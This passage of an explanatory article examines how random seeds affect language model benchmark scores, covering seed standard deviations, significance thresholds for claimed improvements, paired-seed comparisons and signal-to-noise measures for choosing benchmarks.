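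Their MMLU experiment is closer to normal practice. Pretraining a large model 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights. They then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and MMLU training questions, with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near 0% because they didn't produce valid answers, while others scored 25% or more. When it made up more than 20%, all the runs scored around chance or better. With a model three times as large, all the runs reached that level at 10%.

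This is strong evidence that seeds can decide whether a model learns an answer format, but most of the network was already trained, so it doesn't show how often that happens in full pretraining. It also suggests that seeds can change scores most on benchmarks where every answer depends on one ability, such as handling the answer letters in MMLU's usual format. HellaSwag draws on many abilities, so failing to learn one of them would probably move the score only slightly. The split was not visible in the loss on the training text, which had a smooth, single-peaked distribution across seeds, whereas the failed Pythia runs had visible loss spikes.

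Larger models don't always have a smaller spread. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule consistently, but the seed affected which one.

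### Do larger models become more alike?

Benchmark scores show only part of how two models differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models give to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log[ p(s) / q(s) ]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s. It is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. The team averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text. Their five seeds at each size leave out seed 0, which avoids the problem with deduplicated data, but include the 410M outlier seed 3.

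Before training, the models all give every token roughly the same probability, so their predictions are fairly similar. Between about steps 16 and 256 they become much more alike, as they all learn how common each token is. They then diverge until about step 2,000, as they begin to use the context differently. After that, the larger models slowly converge again, while the smallest end up about as different from each other as they were before training. Prediction error falls throughout, even while the models are diverging.

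Kappa could stay flat at about 0.5 while the seeds converged late in training because kappa counts only the chosen answers to benchmark questions, whereas the divergence covers ordinary text, much of which consists of common words. Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", and much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the models were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Benchmark answers often depend on these less common words, which may be why scores can vary between seeds even when the average loss is nearly the same.

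Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that measures based on correlation can be misleading. Two untrained models make almost the same predictions, but the small differences are random, so the correlation between their predictions is close to zero.

The results give some reason to expect the seed SD to shrink as models grow, but they don't establish it. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, and lower divergence on ordinary text doesn't necessarily mean a smaller spread in scores. The pattern was broadly similar on BLiMP, where models choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. BLiMP is a better guide to benchmarks than ordinary text, though it tests grammar rather than the knowledge and reasoning that most benchmarks measure.

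## How the spread compares with reported improvements

Suppose two recipes are equally good and a researcher trains each one n times. Their average scores will still differ by chance. If both have a seed SD of s, the standard error of that difference is

standard error = s √(2/n)

A gap between two recipes passes a two-sided 95% test if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With one run per recipe, that threshold is 2.77 times the standard deviation, s. The table lists the thresholds in points, based on the SDs from Meta's 7B runs (author's calculations).

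| Benchmark | Seed SD | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| COPA | 2.15 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The calculation assumes that both recipes have the same, exactly known SD, that scores are normally distributed, and that the runs are independent. These assumptions make the thresholds somewhat too low. Allowing for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from ten runs raises the thresholds by about 15%. A researcher who has only three runs of each recipe and estimates the SD from those six needs a gap 42% larger than the table shows. If we calculate the SD from only Meta's final checkpoints, the single-run threshold drops to 0.3 points on HellaSwag and rises to 4.9 on HumanEval.

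The threshold for counting a score difference as an improvement can easily be set too low if one forgets that both scores are noisy. The T5 paper, for example, treated scores within two standard deviations of the best as ties, but two runs of the same recipe differ by more than that about 16% of the time (author's calculation).

A gap that fails the test can still help a developer choose between two recipes. If one recipe is truly better by d points, it will score higher in a single run of each with probability Φ(d / (s√2)), where s is the seed SD and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 76% when d equals one seed SD. A developer who has to pick one recipe should usually pick the one that scored higher, but claiming an improvement in a paper requires stronger evidence.

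### Gains in small models

Academic experiments often use models with about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) argues that gains of around 2% at this scale are often due to chance, because a new initialisation or data order can move accuracy by 2 to 4%. A 2-point difference between two single runs passes the 95% test only if the seed SD is below 0.72 points. Allen-Zhu instead compares architectures on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links. This reduces the noise, but the results may not carry over to ordinary text.

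*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. SDs were as high as 2 points for some datasets on most benchmarks. But these are the highest of many rough estimates. If all 25 datasets had a true SD of 1.05 points, the largest of 25 three-run estimates would typically be about 2 (author's calculation).

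An improvement measured with one seed can differ considerably from the average over several. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) added a training penalty that discourages a model's last layers from changing its internal state abruptly. In their main results, the penalty raised a 170-million-parameter model's average score on nine benchmarks from 47.5 to 48.5. An appendix repeats the comparison with ten seeds. The mean gain was 0.41 points, and the penalty lowered the score for three seeds. The main results came from one of the ten seeds, and its baseline score was the third lowest.

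Shibata and colleagues report p = 0.034 from a one-sided test, which tests only for a gain. The two-sided value is about 0.07 (author's calculation). Repeating the experiment on different training data gave the same mean gain with p = 0.005, so the penalty probably helps, though by less than half the headline figure.

Much of the noise comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Its SD across the ten baseline runs was 3.5 points, compared with 0.20 on HellaSwag. BoolQ also accounts for more than half of the mean gain, and the gain on the other eight benchmarks is 0.19 points (author's calculations). Magnusson and colleagues found that BoolQ was the only one of their ten benchmarks on which models of up to 1 billion parameters did not exceed trivial performance, so including it in an average at this size adds mostly noise.

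### Does it help to pair runs by seed?

Researchers can give both recipes the same seeds and compare them one seed at a time. If a lucky seed raises both scores, the luck cancels out in the difference. With a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the standard error becomes

standard error = s √[2(1 − ρ)/n]

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short first phase of training on artificial bracket sequences improves a model that then trains on ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, three baseline runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across ten benchmarks. The runs with the extra phase scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher than the baselines with the same seeds. The SD of these gains is 0.12, compared with about 0.31 if the runs in each pair had been unrelated but had the same spread (author's calculation).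 This is encouraging, but three pairs are too few to estimate ρ well, and the gain is large enough to pass the test without pairing.

In the ten pairs from Shibata and colleagues, however, the correlation is −0.4, so pairing raised the standard error of the mean gain from 0.17 to 0.20. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.8 to 0.3 (author's calculations), which is consistent with a small benefit from pairing but not a large one. This isn't surprising, because even tiny disturbances early in training can lead to different solutions. A change of recipe is a much bigger disturbance, so the two runs in a pair may soon share little of their random variation.

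The effect on BLiMP, the grammar test, also remained unclear after pairing. Yamaguchi and colleagues found changes of −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, while the baseline score varied by 1.6 points. Earlier work had concluded that this kind of training teaches grammar, but these results don't clearly show that.

### Spreading runs over many settings

Running a comparison once in each of several settings can also average out luck. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, but in 12 combinations of model size and training data. They call a gain "stable" if it exceeds its SD across checkpoints, a weak criterion because it ignores variation between seeds. Better evidence is that the average score rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, which would happen 0.3% of the time if the extra phase did nothing and the comparisons were independent (author's calculation).

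*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) applied this idea to five design changes in a small model with about 51.5 million active parameters. The study trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations of these changes, each with two seeds. Every run helps to estimate the effect of every change, because each change is present in half of the runs.

The outcome was loss, measured in nats, a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms. Sengupta estimated a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between runs. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard error of 0.0051 nats (author's calculation), while the average effect of one change across the whole design has a standard error of 0.0013 nats. After correction for 15 comparisons, an effect had to exceed 0.0043 nats to be statistically significant. These figures assume that the variation between runs is the same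 for every combination of changes, and they can't be converted into benchmark points.

One of the changes was a gate on the model's attention layers. It lowered the loss by 0.019 nats in a single run when added alone to the plain baseline, but made no clear difference when averaged over the combinations (+0.0018). Seed noise is unlikely to explain this, because the original gain was 3.7 standard errors (author's calculation). Other changes probably provide the same benefit or reduce the gate's effect. So a gain can be real for one baseline and still disappear when combined with other improvements. Running more seeds of the original comparison would not have revealed this.

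### Does the spread shrink as models grow?

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models at two sizes on 70 billion tokens, with three seeds for each training set. Their main method selects documents whose word frequencies resemble those of seven target benchmarks. They also tested four other benchmarks: LAMBADA, BoolQ, SocialIQA (the everyday reasoning test called SIQA above) and CommonsenseQA, another test of everyday knowledge. Combining the SDs for five of the six training sets gives a more reliable estimate than any three runs alone (author's calculations):

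| Model size | Seed SD, average of 7 target benchmarks | Seed SD, average of 4 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34B | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 3.33B | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The spread in both columns falls as model size increases. The drop on the target benchmarks could easily be chance, but the larger drop on the other four probably isn't, if the runs are independent. Much of that larger drop may come from BoolQ scores varying less between runs of the larger models. An SD of 3.5 points on BoolQ, as in the 170M runs, would by itself give a four-benchmark average an SD of almost 0.9.

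HellaSwag shows no such decline. Its seed SD was 0.20 in Shibata and colleagues' 170M runs, about 0.3 in Yamaguchi and colleagues' 3B runs, and 0.21 in Meta's 7B runs. The recipes differ, and the 3B figure comes from three runs with scores averaged over six checkpoints, but there is no sign of a large reduction over a fortyfold increase in model size. I wouldn't assume that a larger model has a smaller seed SD on a benchmark without measurements on that benchmark.

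Kim and colleagues' gains also show why a single threshold doesn't work for every result. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, their selection method beat random selection by 2.7 points on the target benchmarks at 1.34B. That is above the threshold of about 0.5 points, given three runs each and an SD of 0.33. On the other four benchmarks, the gain was 0.8 points, below the threshold of 1.4 (author's calculations).

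### Which benchmarks can separate recipes?

Heineman and colleagues base their signal-to-noise ratio on the differences between models, not on one model's score as Meta did. Their signal is the gap between the best and worst model, and their noise is checkpoint noise. They divide each by the mean score:

signal-to-noise ratio = [ (highest score − lowest score) / mean ] / [ checkpoint SD / mean ]

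They tested the ratio on the DataDecide models. Magnusson and colleagues had trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of the 25 datasets, which lets researchers check whether small models rank the datasets correctly. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs of datasets for which the small models pick the same winner as the 1B models. Guessing gives 50%, and models with 150 million parameters reached about 80% on the average of ten benchmarks. The 1B models' ranking is slightly uncertain, even though Magnusson and colleagues averaged their scores over three seeds.

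Heineman and colleagues found that, across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy (R = 0.791), while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly. This correlation is probably a little too high, because they compared more than 20 measures of signal and kept the one with the highest correlation. The measure they kept also depends on just two models, so one very bad dataset can make a benchmark look informative.

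A low ratio can also come from noise alone. If 25 models were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the gap between the best and worst would still be about 3.9 SDs (author's calculation), so a benchmark that can't distinguish between models could have a ratio near 4. At 1 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2 on GSM8k and 1.9 on MATH, and on both benchmarks the results of 150M models predicted which larger model would score higher about as well as chance.

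Scoring in bits per byte helped most on such difficult benchmarks. This continuous metric is the negative log probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so a lower value is better. Heineman and colleagues compared it with the usual metric for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
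|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8k | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

Using continuous metrics improved decision accuracy on 90% of their 30 benchmarks. This is better evidence for continuous metrics than Meta's ten runs because it comes from different recipes. But they measured decision accuracy using the same metric for the small and large models. The 90% decision accuracy on MATH therefore means that the small models' results can usually be used to predict which 1B model will assign more probability to the correct answers, and that model won't necessarily solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested the more useful prediction for multiple-choice benchmarks, using small models'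 answer probabilities to predict the accuracy of 1B models. On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, more than 80% of the decisions were correct with 0.01% of the compute.

Averaging the last few checkpoints brought a smaller improvement. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the 60M and the 1B models, decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, but it barely changed on many individual benchmarks and fell slightly on a few. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a larger effect on BLiMP, where the gain at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign from the six-checkpoint average in half of their 12 combinations. In one case, a gain of 2.9 points became a loss of 0.3. But averaging checkpoints can't remove lasting differences between seeds, and the three BLiMP gains that disagreed in sign were already averages over six checkpoints.

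### A better model or a better recipe?

The MultiBERTs distinction between a trained model and the procedure that made it also matters for released models. The seed SD matters for claims that one released model's recipe is better than another's, but not for claims that the model itself scores higher, because users get that particular model even if it came from a lucky run.

Shibata and colleagues fine-tuned their largest models, a 3.4B model trained with their penalty and one trained without it, using five fine-tuning seeds for each. The model with the penalty scored higher every time (p = 0.00001), which is very strong evidence that it was a better starting point for fine-tuning. But there was only one pretraining run per recipe, so results from the five fine-tuning seeds can't establish whether the penalty caused the difference.

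The same problem arises with larger models, where repeated training is rarely affordable. Kim and colleagues tested their document selection late in the training of a company's 30-billion-parameter model. The version trained on the full data mix of about 2 trillion tokens scored 75.6% on MMLU, and the version trained on 200 billion tokens with selected web text scored 74.3%. The sampling error of the difference is at most about 0.5 points (author's calculation), so the full-mix model is very likely better at questions of this kind. It is less clear whether the full mix would score higher again if training were repeated, because Kim and colleagues give only one score per version. Meta's seed SD for MMLU doesn't help here, because it comes from models that scored close to chance. None of these studies measured a seed SD for models above 7 billion parameters.
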